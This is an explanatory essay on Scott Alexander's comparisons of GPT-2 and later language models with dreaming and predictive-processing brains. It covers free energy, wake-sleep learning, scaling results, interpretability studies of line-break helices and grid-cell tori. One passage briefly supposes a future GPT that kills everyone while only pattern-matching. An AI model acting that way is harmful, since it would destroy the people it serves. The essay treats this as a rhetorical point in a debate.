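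The second premise could be false even if the first is true. Brains and GPT-2 would then face a similar problem but solve it differently, so it would be true only that they have a similar job, not that they work the same way. This would weaken the dream comparison most, because it depends on inferring how a system works from the kind of mistake it makes, and two systems that learn differently could make the same mistake for unrelated reasons.

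Alexander's evidence for the third premise is the sentences with blanks. They are unusually easy to complete, and one is a misquotation. As a Slate Star Codex commenter called JASSCC hinted, Darth Vader actually says "No, I am your father", not "Luke, I am your father". People complete the sentence that way because they have heard others misquote it. This helps Alexander a little, since a model trained on web pages would probably give the same wrong answer for the same reason.

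Completing a sentence is a reader's skill, but Alexander also says that prediction is "how you can speak or write at all". Someone who has left their keys in the freezer will say "in the freezer" when asked where the keys are, because that is where they are, however improbable the word. If people predict only when they listen and read, GPT-2 resembles a reader who guesses ahead, and the essays that impressed people are the part of its behaviour least like ours. Evidence from brain recordings is mixed on this point. In the McGovern Institute's *Artificial intelligence sheds light on how the brain processes language* (2021), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that nobody has found a brain circuit or learning mechanism corresponding to the way such models process text, though the findings fit the idea that prediction matters in language.

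The fourth premise supports the forecast in the title of the second post, that GPT-2 is a step toward general intelligence. If GPT-2 lacks some component that a person has, better prediction of text may never supply it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes roughly this view in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He counts himself among the nativists, who hold that intelligence grows from inborn starting points, such as a mechanism for representing physical objects. Alexander's nearly blank slate belongs to the opposing tradition. A commenter called jp had a different component in mind. A person can picture a dog and count its legs, whereas GPT-2 has only text about dogs. *GPT-2* adds a third candidate, arguing that only a social actor with interests of its own can write text that intervenes in human affairs.

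The forecast could come true even if the first three premises are false. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does, and a text predictor might also match people using a method that no brain uses. Evidence about the cortex is therefore relevant to whether GPT-2 works like us, but much less relevant to how capable its successors could become.

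### Are the samples really dreamlike?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented on the Slate Star Codex post that the samples seemed "so much more *structured* and *on-topic*" than his dreams. They reminded him instead of a mediocre student who keeps repeating the required theme in the hope of a C minus. The Civil War essay that Alexander quoted supports his view, since it confuses the war with the founding of the republic but stays on the subject of American history. Another commenter noticed that the essay's prompt began "For today's homework assignment", and that GPT-2 had produced something very like homework.

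Alexander compared GPT-2's samples with his own idea of a dream, not with dream reports. Reports would help, but people write them when they are awake. One commenter, Mary, suspected that most of what we think of as a dream is the waking mind trying to make sense of it. If she is right, a report would be more orderly than the dream, and the resemblance to GPT-2 could come partly from the reporting.

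Alexander saw that his theory did not yet explain the resemblance, even if it is real. A brain left to predict freely should predict likely things, but Aragorn teaching maths is, he says, "a terrible thing to predict". He considered three explanations and admitted that he did not really understand the neuroscience and machine learning behind the first two.

### Simplifying the model overnight

The first explanation comes from a 2014 paper by Allan Hobson, Charles Hong and Karl Friston. They describe the brain as having a "virtual model of the world", which prediction errors correct during the day but not in dreams. They propose that the brain simplifies this model at night. Alexander adds that some studies suggest synapses grow about 20 per cent stronger over a day, which would make this nightly simplification useful.

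But he could not see how it would work. The simplest possible model is that "the world is a uniform gray void", and its only flaw is that it doesn't match the data. Simplifying a model seems to make sense only while something checks its accuracy, and a sleeping brain has almost no data to check it against.

Hobson, Hong and Friston rely on another way of writing free energy:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

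Complexity minus accuracy is the same quantity as surprisal plus divergence, with the terms regrouped. Complexity is the distance between the brain's current guess about the causes of its input and what it expected before the input arrived. Accuracy is the average log probability of the input given the guessed causes.

In the example of the foxes and dogs at the fence, pointed ears move the guess from 0.5 to 0.8 for a fox. That costs about 0.28 bits of complexity. Since 80 per cent of the foxes and 20 per cent of the dogs have such ears, the accuracy is

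0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

and the free energy again comes to 0.28 + 0.72 = 1 bit. A brain that stays at 0.5 has no complexity to pay for, but its worse accuracy, −1.32, accounts for the whole of its 1.32 bits.

Now suppose the observer falls asleep and there are no ears to explain. The accuracy term drops out, and free energy is lowest when complexity is zero, so the guess drifts back to 0.5. This answers part of Alexander's puzzle. Complexity is the distance from what the brain already expects. A brain that has lived among foxes and dogs does not expect a grey void, so believing in one would increase complexity. Without sensory input, the model falls back on its own expectations, which include what it has learned about the world.

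That works for passing guesses but not for the connections that store the expectations, so Alexander's objection was a good one. A connection's complexity is how far it has moved from its state before learning. If accuracy counted for nothing, the brain would minimize complexity overnight by undoing everything it had ever learned, which would bring back Alexander's void.

A brain can keep a record of accuracy after the data are gone. By the end of the day, each connection has an estimated strength and a degree of confidence in that estimate, which together summarize the evidence for it. Suppose that one connection improved the day's accuracy by 3 bits but adds 5 bits of complexity. Removing it lowers free energy by 2 bits. Another adds the same complexity but improved accuracy by 40 bits, so removing it would raise free energy by 35. A brain with such a record could drop the first and keep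 the second without new sensory input. Friston, Hobson and others later applied the mathematics of this kind of comparison, which they call Bayesian model reduction, to sleep. The simpler model may even predict better the next day, because a connection that explains very little often reflects a coincidence, such as every fox that day having passed in the rain.

Alexander also asked why simplifying a model should involve running nonsense through it. The formula does not explain why, since a brain could compare the two connections without experiencing anything. GPT-2 also does not simplify itself when it writes. Its weights stay fixed, so it is as complex at the end of the Legolas story as it was at the beginning. Engineers often simplify artificial networks by adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, but they apply it while training the network for accuracy, so the network needs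 no separate phase like sleep.

### Networks that have to dream

Machine learning researchers gave Alexander a different explanation: some artificial networks dream as part of their normal operation. The clearest case is the wake-sleep algorithm that Clark describes, in which a network has recognition connections and generating connections, and each set is used to train the other. In the waking phase, real data such as the pixels of a handwritten digit set the bottom row of units. Each unit above switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the units below it, producing one complete guess about the causes of the data. The program treats that guess as correct and adjusts the generating connections so that each level would have given a higher probability to the actual state of the level below. In the sleeping phase, the top units switch on or off with learned probabilities,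 and activity passes down the network to produce an invented image at the bottom. The program uses that image to train the recognition connections.

Both kinds of adjustment follow the same rule. The change in a connection's weight is the learning rate, times the sending unit's state (1 if on, 0 if off), times the difference between the receiving unit's state and the probability, according to the connections being adjusted, that it would be on. If both units are on, the probability was 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. These values are all available at the two ends of the connection, so the network can learn without backpropagation.

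This is a better answer to the question about nonsense, because an invented image comes with a record of the causes that produced it, which real data lack. The recognition connections can be trained to recover those causes. Early in training, the invented images look nothing like real data, so they are poor training material. They become more useful as the generating connections improve.

Alexander's contacts also mentioned Boltzmann machines, a design from the 1980s. These too alternate between two phases. In the first, real data fix the values of some units, and the network strengthens the connections between units that are active together. In the second, the network runs freely and weakens the connections between units that are active together, which stops it from reinforcing patterns it generated itself. This matches Alexander's description of networks that hallucinate something and "then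 forget that they did so".

GPT-2's training has no such phase. It has no separate set of recognition connections that need target answers, because the text already supplies the answer to every prediction. During training, GPT-2 does not take its own guesses as input. If it gives "dog" the highest probability and the text has "fox", the next prediction starts from "fox". Its output becomes its input only when somebody uses it to write, and by then the weights no longer change. Alexander imagined a researcher hearing about dreams and saying that "all our neural nets do that too", which is true of some networks but not of GPT-2, the one he was writing about.

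### Do weak predictors sound dreamlike?

His third suggestion was that "maybe this is just what bad prediction machines sound like". Keeping track of characters and settings may be the hardest part of predicting language, and therefore the first to fail, whether the machine is too small or the brain is saving energy at night. This is the most promising of the three suggestions, because it doesn't require a sleeping phase and we can test it on later models. If he was right, better predictors should write less dreamlike text.

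A modest improvement on each token can make a whole story much more likely to be coherent. Suppose that one token in a hundred introduces something that doesn't fit the story, and that these slips occur independently. The chance that a story of 400 tokens contains none is 0.99^400, or about 2 per cent. If the rate falls to one in a thousand, the chance rises to about 67 per cent.

A model's mistakes are not independent, because it continues from whatever text is already there. Once a second Ring has appeared, later sentences have to accommodate it, and a model that learned only from human text has had no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Alexander's idea of prediction without a check fits well here, because a dreamer who has acquired a second Ring also gets no outside evidence that there was only ever one.

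Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same text, which allows a small test. Accuracy in predicting the final word of a passage rose from 46 per cent for the smallest model to 63 per cent for the largest, and surprisal fell from about 5.1 bits to 3.1. The bigger, better predictors made better use of distant context, but predicting one word correctly requires much less than keeping a whole story consistent.

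GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, provides a larger test. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and also learned only by predicting the next word, as the blogger Gwern Branwen describes in *Scaling hypothesis*. OpenAI reported in its paper that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It also acknowledged that GPT-3 could still lose coherence and contradict itself over longer passages. Both findings fit Alexander's suggestion, since the better predictor was less dreamlike and its remaining faults were the long-range ones he had picked out.

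Chatbots released since then can keep a cast of characters consistent for many pages, but they are weaker evidence. Their makers trained them further with human feedback after the predictive stage, as *Against LLM Reductionism* notes of ChatGPT. Raters presumably mark down stories that contradict themselves, so this training could make a model's stories more coherent without making it better at predicting text. A cleaner test would use models of several sizes trained only to predict text, and ask readers to count the contradictions in each story without knowing which model wrote it.

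Even then, dreamlike text would not always mean a weak predictor. Gurkenglas, a commenter on Alexander's Slate Star Codex post about chess, pointed out that GPT-2 was predicting how the game would continue, not trying to win. If its opponent blundered, it might predict a game between "two blundering fools" and play accordingly. In the same way, a perfect predictor given the first page of a dream diary would write a dream.

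How dreamlike the text seems also depends on how the program picks words. GPT-2's samples come from drawing words at random according to their probabilities. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that if the program instead looks for the most probable continuation, GPT-2 tends to repeat the same phrases. That text doesn't read like a dream, even though the network is the same and predicts just as well.

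Much weaker predictors do not sound dreamlike either. The Markov chains Alexander mentioned tend to produce word salad because they become incoherent within a sentence. GPT-2 seems to have reached a stage where its sentences were coherent but its stories were not. A Slate Star Codex commenter, nameless1, remembered school slang for answers like this that translates roughly as "making rice", meaning that every grain is digestible but the whole has no shape.

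None of this tests the other half of Alexander's suggestion, that a dreaming brain is a weak predictor. He imagined it running at "5% capacity" but gave no source for the figure, which is much too low if taken literally. Brain scans from the 1990s indicate that in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brain as a whole uses about as much energy as it does awake. However, parts of the frontal lobes that help with planning and with checking one's own thoughts are much less active. Alexander could therefore say that the dreaming brain predicts at close to full strength, but without the checks that would normally rule out Aragorn being a maths teacher. That would make the dreamer more like GPT-2 in one respect, since both would be short of the "higher level functions" that waking readers use when a sentence stops making sense. Those functions would then also be the main difference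 between GPT-2 and a person who is awake, though Alexander barely discusses them in the post.

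## How a system is trained and how it thinks: the 2026 argument

Alexander's 2019 comparison between GPT-2 and a dreaming person depended on predictive processing. His 2026 post also contains an argument that works without that theory, though he does not separate the two. He reached this argument through a dispute with Gary Marcus in 2022 and a post about chatbots in 2023.

Marcus had offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to the still unreleased GPT-4, he would find plenty of failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He thought that language models lack "cognitive models of the world" and that more text would not supply them. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander turned down the bet because he expected the failures too. They disagreed about what a world-model is. Alexander took Marcus to mean a special ability that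 somebody would have to add. Alexander thought that a mass of barely specialised neurons, biological or artificial, first learns shallow patterns such as edges, then deeper ones as it grows and sees more. He thought that modelling the world was among the deepest.

Alexander put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. Nobody thinks a five-year-old is missing a part of the brain that adults have. He also quoted interviews that the Soviet psychologist Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. The man said a large city should have some. Alexander concluded that people have to build logic out of weaker abilities, which is plausible, but the interview provides little evidence about world-models. The man knew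 where camels are usually found but would not reason from a premise he had no grounds to believe. Marcus's complaint about GPT-3 was nearly the opposite, that it handles words well but knows nothing about the things they refer to.

Alexander described himself as "close to 50-50" on whether scaling alone would produce world-models. His fallback was that language models may not do what humans do, but what they do is powerful and dangerous anyway. He imagined a future GPT that kills everyone, and alien archaeologists who later decide it had no real intelligence and only matched patterns from the careers of Caesar and Alexander the Great. Even if the aliens were right, the humans would still be dead. This fallback drops the 2019 claim that GPT works like a brain but keeps the forecast that its successors could do almost anything.

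Alexander compared language models with people again in January 2023, in *Janus' Simulators*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Janus, a pseudonymous writer, had argued that GPT is a simulator, which continues a text as the text's apparent author would, rather than an agent with a goal or an oracle that answers questions. Alexander concluded that ChatGPT is GPT playing a single character, a helpful and harmless assistant, because human raters rewarded it for doing so. He then applied the idea to people, writing that "We're both prediction engines fine-tuned with RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In his account, babies start as pure predictors, and their parents' rewards and punishments produce a character that they come to mistake for themselves.

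He apologised for this part of the post, which offers no evidence about babies. One reader objected that the five children they had watched grow up had strong wants and distinct personalities from birth. Another replied that Alexander has written a lot about heredity and was only describing what upbringing adds. That reply answers the objection to the idea of the self as a learned character, but not to the claim that a baby is only a predictor.

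In the 2023 post, Alexander also wrote that GPT "just does very mechanical text prediction in a non-agentic way", and he did not expect this to change however good the predictions became. His evidence was that GPT, asked to continue a manuscript held at Oxford, would never think of phoning the librarian. This example concerns how GPT acts, but "mechanical" suggests something about how it thinks. That fits poorly with his 2026 argument that nobody can infer how GPT thinks from the fact that it predicts text.

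### One system described at four levels

An article in The Argument by the journalist Kelsey Piper, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, prompted the 2026 post. Piper ran a small, pure text predictor on her laptop and gave it a question about who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with invented details of a politician's career, because history books usually follow such a phrase with more about the man. Today's chatbots answer the question, so Piper argued that they are not simply next-token predictors. Some of her readers replied that the chatbots' further training only adds layers to a machine that basically still predicts tokens.

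Alexander let them have that point and asked what follows from it. In his view, very little, because people who say "just a next-token predictor" take a description of how a system learned for a description of how it thinks. In the post on Astral Codex Ten he compares humans and AIs at several levels:

| Level | Human beings | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
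| How it learns | Predicting the next sense-datum | Predicting the next token |
| What it learns | A world-model and ordinary reasoning | Probably the same |
| How the hardware does it | Doughnut-shaped patterns of brain activity | Helical patterns of network activity |

A genome has no room for a person's native vocabulary or their mother's face, so people inherit ways of learning instead. Companies likewise don't write facts into an AI by hand. In both cases, the learning algorithm builds whatever helps it predict. Someone who meets a tiger will predict the next few seconds better if they know that tigers pounce, and better still if they can work out where this one will land. Alexander says children learn addition partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He admits this is oversimplified. An older child doing a sum carries the one and recites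 the order of operations, without feeling that they are predicting anything.

For the bottom row, he took two examples from the research literature, one of what goes on inside a trained network and one of what goes on inside a brain.

### How Claude finds the end of a line

Old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A model that predicts such text must also predict the line breaks, but its input is a list of tokens that doesn't indicate how many characters each one has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

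In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters including its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the right prediction is a line break. A shorter word such as "tin" would have fit.

The model first estimates how long the line is so far. Some of its early attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters. They then correct for tokens that are unusually long or short. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the line's length from the network's activity, the classifiers were typically off by about 5 characters.

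They then averaged the activity for each length from 1 to 150 characters. The 150 averages lie along a curve that twists like a helix, and almost all of the curve fits within six dimensions of the network's activity. A straight line would be simpler, but neighbouring lengths would be too close together to tell apart unless the line were extremely long. Giving each length its own dimension would keep them apart, but it would use 150 dimensions for one small task. Alexander explains this trade-off correctly in a footnote he calls "half-hearted".

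A curve also makes it easy to compare the current length with the maximum width. A circle is enough to show how. Place lengths around it at 2 degrees per character, so that 42 is at 84 degrees, and place widths on the same scale, so that 50 is at 100. An attention head scores a pair of points by their inner product, which on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If the head first turns all the lengths by 16 degrees, 42 lands on the same spot as 50 and scores the maximum:

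cos(84° + 16° − 100°) = cos 0° = 1

A length of 20 would score only cos 44°, or about 0.72. The head therefore responds most strongly when eight characters remain, at any width. The real curve, with its extra dimensions, separates the lengths more sharply. A single head gives almost the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17, so the model combines several heads that turn the curve by different amounts.

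The space remaining and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, that boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't about 91 per cent of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. When they deleted those six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they swapped in the average activity for a different line length, the prediction of a line break changed to match. Inserting the string "@@" into the aluminium example drew some of the counting heads away from the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new one. The string marks positions in files that record changes to computer code. Of 180 other pairs of characters, most had a moderate effect,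 and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code.

### The torus in the rat's brain

Alexander chose "the entorhinal cells in the hippocampus" as a human equivalent, but the entorhinal cortex is a separate, neighbouring region that provides much of the hippocampus's input. The two are easy to confuse because both contain cells that track location. Place cells in the hippocampus typically fire in one part of a room, while each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many points, spaced like the corners of triangular floor tiles.

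The original recordings also come from rats, not people. For *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) put probes into the entorhinal region of three rats and identified six modules, groups of grid cells that work together. When a rat walks one grid spacing along an axis of the grid, every cell in an ideal module returns to its starting state. The same happens along a second axis at 60 degrees to the first. A map of the module's possible states is therefore a rhombus whose opposite edges join to form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

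The researchers checked for a torus by counting holes. Points spread over a torus form one connected piece, with two independent loops around it and one hollow space inside. All six modules had this signature while the rats searched for food in an open box. They kept it on a wheel-shaped track, where the firing of individual cells no longer formed a regular grid. Five of the six modules also had it during REM sleep, and four had it during deep sleep.

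The torus of a single grid-cell module has two dimensions, although Alexander's source describes these toroidal manifolds as "high-dimensional". *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* describes the torus as a low-dimensional structure inside a high-dimensional space with one dimension for each cell. Only a combination of several modules gives a torus with many dimensions, two for each module.

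Alexander presents the helix and the torus as strange tricks of the kind that systems learn through prediction. This is fair for the helix, because everything in a language model's weights comes from training, and most of the training is prediction. He has no such evidence for the torus. Gardner and colleagues interpret it as a sign of an attractor network, in which the connections between cells allow only certain patterns of joint activity, regardless of sensory input. They did not investigate whether rats acquire those connections by predicting sense data. The torus may also partly reflect the brain's rhythms, since di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key part in making it appear.

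### What a training objective leaves open

The post combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that a training objective does not describe the thinking it produces. The other is that people are next-sense-datum predictors and resemble language models for that reason.

The claim about objectives does not depend on predictive processing or any other theory of the brain. Evolution produced people by favouring traits that helped them have children, but someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about children. Alexander's best example is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that exists because his ancestors reproduced. One clear case like this is enough to refute the inference from "the process selected for X" to "the result only ever does X".

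A reader of the post added what may be a stronger argument. Another kind of training could in principle produce the same weights as text prediction, and two networks with the same weights compute the same things, however they were trained. So knowing how a network was trained is not enough to tell whether it reasons.

The evolution example removes a bad argument against thinking in language models, but it does not show that they think. A table of word counts also serves to predict text, and it really is just a next-word predictor. To find out whether a language model thinks, we would have to look inside it or at what it can do.

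Training also gives much more detailed feedback than evolution does, which weakens the analogy. Evolution selects on whether an organism reproduces, and that depends very little on any one of its thoughts. Training computes a loss for every token and adjusts the language model after every batch of text. We should therefore expect the training objective to shape what a model writes much more visibly than evolution shapes how anyone does algebra. Alexander admits a different flaw in the analogy, that evolution's proper counterpart is the AI company, not text prediction.

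That mark is the basis of the best objection in the comments. One reader argued that if you want to know whether a court case cited by a chatbot exists, it is more useful to think of the chatbot as writing text that might plausibly follow your question than as trying to tell you the truth. Alexander can accept this. Evolution explains why people eat too much sugar without describing what they think as they eat, and text prediction can explain invented citations in the same way. But then calling a chatbot a next-token predictor tells us something useful about it. Alexander's title says that next-token predictor is an AI's job and not its species, but knowing a person's job often helps us predict their mistakes.

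### When prediction is harder than writing

The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a related conclusion from the difficulty of the task. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, so a system trained on human text isn't necessarily limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, as many assume. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to pick 59 and 61 and multiply them. A model that has read as far as "3599" has to factorise it to work out that 59 comes next. A model that couldn't do this, and treated all 17 primes up to 59 as equally likely, would have a surprisal of about 4.1 bits for that entry, while one that could factorise would have none. If the page had listed the factors before the product, the model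 would only have needed to multiply.

Much of the text on the internet is harder to predict than to write. A team may have needed months of experiments to obtain the numbers in a results section, and a rapper may have spent an hour on a verse, but a model gets only a fixed number of steps to predict each token. Even mistakes are harder to predict than to make, since a person can slip without any effort, while predicting the slip requires knowing that person very well.

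*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to a transcript in which a student interviews a physics professor. An AI that can predict the professor's answer to a new question must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor does. That follows, but only if the AI can actually predict the answer. The loss also rewards factorising huge numbers, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't learn to do that. He has shown that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not how far training will get.

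Alexander and Yudkowsky both deny that training on text prediction severely limits what a model can do, but they disagree about what develops inside the model. Yudkowsky thinks predicting text is a different task from being human, and a harder one, so it would be surprising "if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do". Alexander expects models to form a world-model much like ours.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that he shows only that GPT's training task is a prediction task, while his title says that GPTs *are* predictors. By Alexander's reasoning the complaint is fair, because Yudkowsky goes straight from how a system learned to what it is. The commenter also pointed out that the reason to expect different thinking would have to be that the tasks differ, not that one is harder.

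Another objection in the comments is that brains, if they are predictors, also face a task that no human performs perfectly. Predicting the activity of the light receptors in a human retina is, in the limit, as hard as predicting all the text on the internet, because either could depend on almost anything in the world. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was comparing the training task with a human level of ability, not with a perfect human predictor. On that reading, his point about the ceiling still holds, but he loses his reason to expect language models to think in an alien way. Any difference in thinking would have to come from what brains and language models predict and how each is built.

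### Is a line counter a world-model?

Alexander says that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model", and the line-break study is the only language-model research he offers in support. Line length appears nowhere in the model's input, so the model has to infer it, and the experiments with altered activity show that the inferred length affects the prediction. This does rule out the caricature Alexander mocks, in which the model predicts a line break only from how often one follows the last token.

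But the length of a line is a fact about the text, whereas Alexander explains world-models using tigers, which are things in the world. The closest equivalent in the line-break example is aluminium. To predict the line break, the model must identify the element with atomic number 13 as aluminium, and the study explains this step least. Gurnee and colleagues found a component that promotes the word "aluminum", but they worked out the geometry only for quantities such as lengths and distances. They say it is difficult to do the same for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale. They chose line-breaking because models do it well, and they suspect that this is why the mechanism turned out to be so tidy.

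The mechanism also appears outside Claude. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. At first, the model's line breaks missed the target by an average of 13.5 characters. The researchers then trained it to make the helix more regular, without scoring its answers, and the average error fell to 7.3. Ordinary training on the answers brought the error down to 4.6.

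In their other experiment, they asked the model questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model uses circular patterns to answer these questions, and it got 36.3 per cent of them right. Training that sharpened the circles raised this to 73.3 per cent. But when they transplanted only the sharpened circles into the original model, it scored 37.3 per cent, so most of the improvement depended on changes elsewhere in the network. Even when researchers have found a neat structure and shown that it matters, much of the computation may happen outside it.

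### Does the same objective produce the same mind?

Alexander calls the helices and toroids "approximately equally creepy", which he says makes sense because "the same inhuman process" produced both. Gurnee and colleagues found a closer biological match than the torus. The model has components that are each active over a range of line lengths, much as a place cell is active over a stretch of a track, and the ranges get wider as the lines get longer. Animals' sense of number similarly gets less exact as the numbers increase.

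The study also suggests a reason for such resemblances that has nothing to do with prediction. The researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one in Claude, although the simulation contained no text and nothing to predict. The shape appears whenever many values have to fit into a few dimensions while staying distinct from one another. Any brain or network that represents a smoothly varying quantity has that problem, however it learned. Similar curves in brains and networks are therefore weak evidence that the two learn in the same way.

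Alexander is most interested in how people and AIs resemble each other in ordinary reasoning, such as carrying the one in addition. There is another explanation for this likeness too. Textbooks and web pages are full of problems that people have worked out step by step. For a model that is far from perfect at prediction, the easiest way to predict the next line of a calculation may be to follow the same steps. If so, AIs reason like us because they learned from our writing, and they would do so even if the brain did not learn by prediction. A model trained with the same objective on recordings of whale song might have very little in common with us.

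Alexander allows for some of this. He attributes the algorithmic differences between brains and AIs to what each had to predict, which leaves out differences in their machinery. He also treats prediction as settled for humans, though his support for it in this post is a Wikipedia definition and the remark that neuroscience increasingly considers predictive coding a key principle of the brain. One reader objected that most theories of predictive coding do not present it as the only way the mind works. Another replied that next-token prediction is likewise only the objective of one phase of an AI's training, and not a mechanism. The reply is correct about AIs but doesn't address the objection, which was about brains.

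## Whether cortex learns by predicting its input

Alexander's comparison holds only if the brain forecasts its next input, as a language model does. In the simplest predictive coding models, a higher level "predicts" only the current activity of the level below, so "reconstructs" would be clearer. The best-known of these models is Rao and Ballard's 1999 network.

### Reconstructing a photograph

Rao and Ballard trained their network on several thousand patches from five photographs of natural scenes. At the lower level, each group of 32 model neurons receives a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Each neuron represents a pattern of light and dark. The network reconstructs the patch by adding these patterns together, each weighted by its neuron's activity. The upper level covers three overlapping patches and reconstructs the activity of the lower neurons in the same way.

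Two errors adjust each lower neuron, much like the two pulls on the estimate in Bogacz's food example. One is the difference between the image and its reconstruction. The other is the difference between the neuron's activity and the activity the upper level predicts. Rao and Ballard gave the image ten times the precision of the predictions from above. The network also changes its patterns, more slowly, to reduce the remaining errors. After training, the lower patterns looked like the edges and bars that many cells respond to in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

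The network also reproduced end-stopping, in which some V1 cells respond strongly to a short bar but much less when the bar extends beyond the small part of the scene that the cell covers. Rao and Ballard proposed that these cells signal prediction error, whereas other researchers had suggested that they detect corners, curves or the ends of lines. In natural scenes, a short piece of edge usually belongs to a longer one, so the upper level predicts that it will continue. A long bar matches that prediction and therefore leaves less error than a short one. Koch and Poggio (1999) commented on the model in *Predicting the visual world: silence is golden*.

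Of the 32 error neurons in the middle group, 28 were end-stopped, meaning that their response to a long bar was less than half their peak response. When Rao and Ballard disabled the connections from the upper level, only 5 were still end-stopped. This shows that predictions from the upper level cause end-stopping in the model, but not that they do so in a brain. Rao and Ballard acknowledged that neurons within a single area might produce some of these effects by inhibiting one another, and that part of their equations could be rewritten that way.

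Whether a network reconstructs its current input or forecasts the next one affects what it has to learn. A network with enough neurons could reconstruct an image perfectly by copying it, without learning anything about what the image shows. Rao and Ballard's network has only 32 neurons to describe 256 pixels, so it has to find patterns that natural scenes have in common. A network that forecasts cannot copy an input that has not arrived. The closest it can get to copying is repeating the previous input, which works well when little changes, as with a newsreader at a desk, but badly for a moving tiger. Alexander's argument that prediction leads to knowledge about tigers is therefore much stronger for a brain that forecasts.

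Rao and Ballard described an extension in which activity at one moment predicts activity at the next, but they did not use it because still images were enough for their purpose. William Lotter, Gabriel Kreiman and David Cox later trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of a video. In 2020 they reported that it reproduced a range of responses found in visual cortex, along with some visual illusions. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* describes a model in which neurons in the upper layers of the cortex use slightly older input to predict the signal now reaching a deeper layer, with that signal serving as the training target.

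A brain probably has to forecast to some extent, because its signals are always a little out of date. If a visual signal takes 50 milliseconds to process, a ball thrown at 20 metres per second moves a metre in that time. Neuroscientists use "prediction" for both reconstruction and forecasting. In *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, Shipp (2024) includes both the future path of a moving object and features of the present scene, such as its three-dimensional layout, among the things a neural prediction may be about.

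### Expectations in the visual cortex

The cortex learns by prediction only if it has expectations about its input, some of its neurons signal the difference between what it expected and what arrived, and those signals change the connections between neurons so that the next prediction is better. A brain could have expectations without computing errors, for example by preparing the neurons it expects to need. It could also use errors only to direct attention and learn in some other way.

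There is good evidence that the visual cortex forms expectations. In 2016 Aris Fiser and colleagues let mice run repeatedly through a virtual tunnel with patterns on its walls. As the mice got to know the tunnel, some V1 neurons became active just before the pattern that usually came next, so they were predicting it and not just reconstructing what was in front of the mouse. Nerve fibres that reach V1 from the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, showed similar anticipation. When the researchers left out a pattern the mice had learned to expect, V1 responded strongly to its absence.

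### When the scene stops moving

Much of the evidence for error signals also comes from running mice. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener put mice on a treadmill that controlled a virtual scene, so that the walls moved past as the mice ran. Occasionally the researchers froze the scene while a mouse was still running. Using a microscope that shows calcium entering cells as they fire, they saw some neurons in the upper layers of V1 respond strongly to the freeze. That would be surprising if V1 only responded to what the eyes receive, since a frozen scene contains less movement.

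Firing rates can't go below zero, so a nearly silent neuron can't signal that input was weaker than expected by firing much less. This is one reason to expect two types of error neuron. In a review of *A functional influence based circuit motif*, a referee describes positive error neurons, which fire when something appears that the animal's movements did not predict, and negative error neurons, which fire when an expected input is missing. The neurons that responded to the frozen scene would be negative error neurons.

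The mice seem to learn the expectation. In 2017 Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Keller reared some mice in a virtual world that moved normally as they ran, and others in one that moved regardless of what they did. The responses to a freeze depended strongly on which world a mouse grew up in. A class of inhibitory neurons also briefly became less active during the freeze, which released the error neurons from inhibition. This is roughly how a circuit might subtract one signal from another.

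Some of these responses may simply be reactions to a moving pattern that suddenly stops. Other researchers showed mice drifting stripes that moved independently of the mice's running, and V1 neurons still responded strongly when the stripes stopped. The responses were larger while the mice ran, but running might just make V1 more responsive in general.

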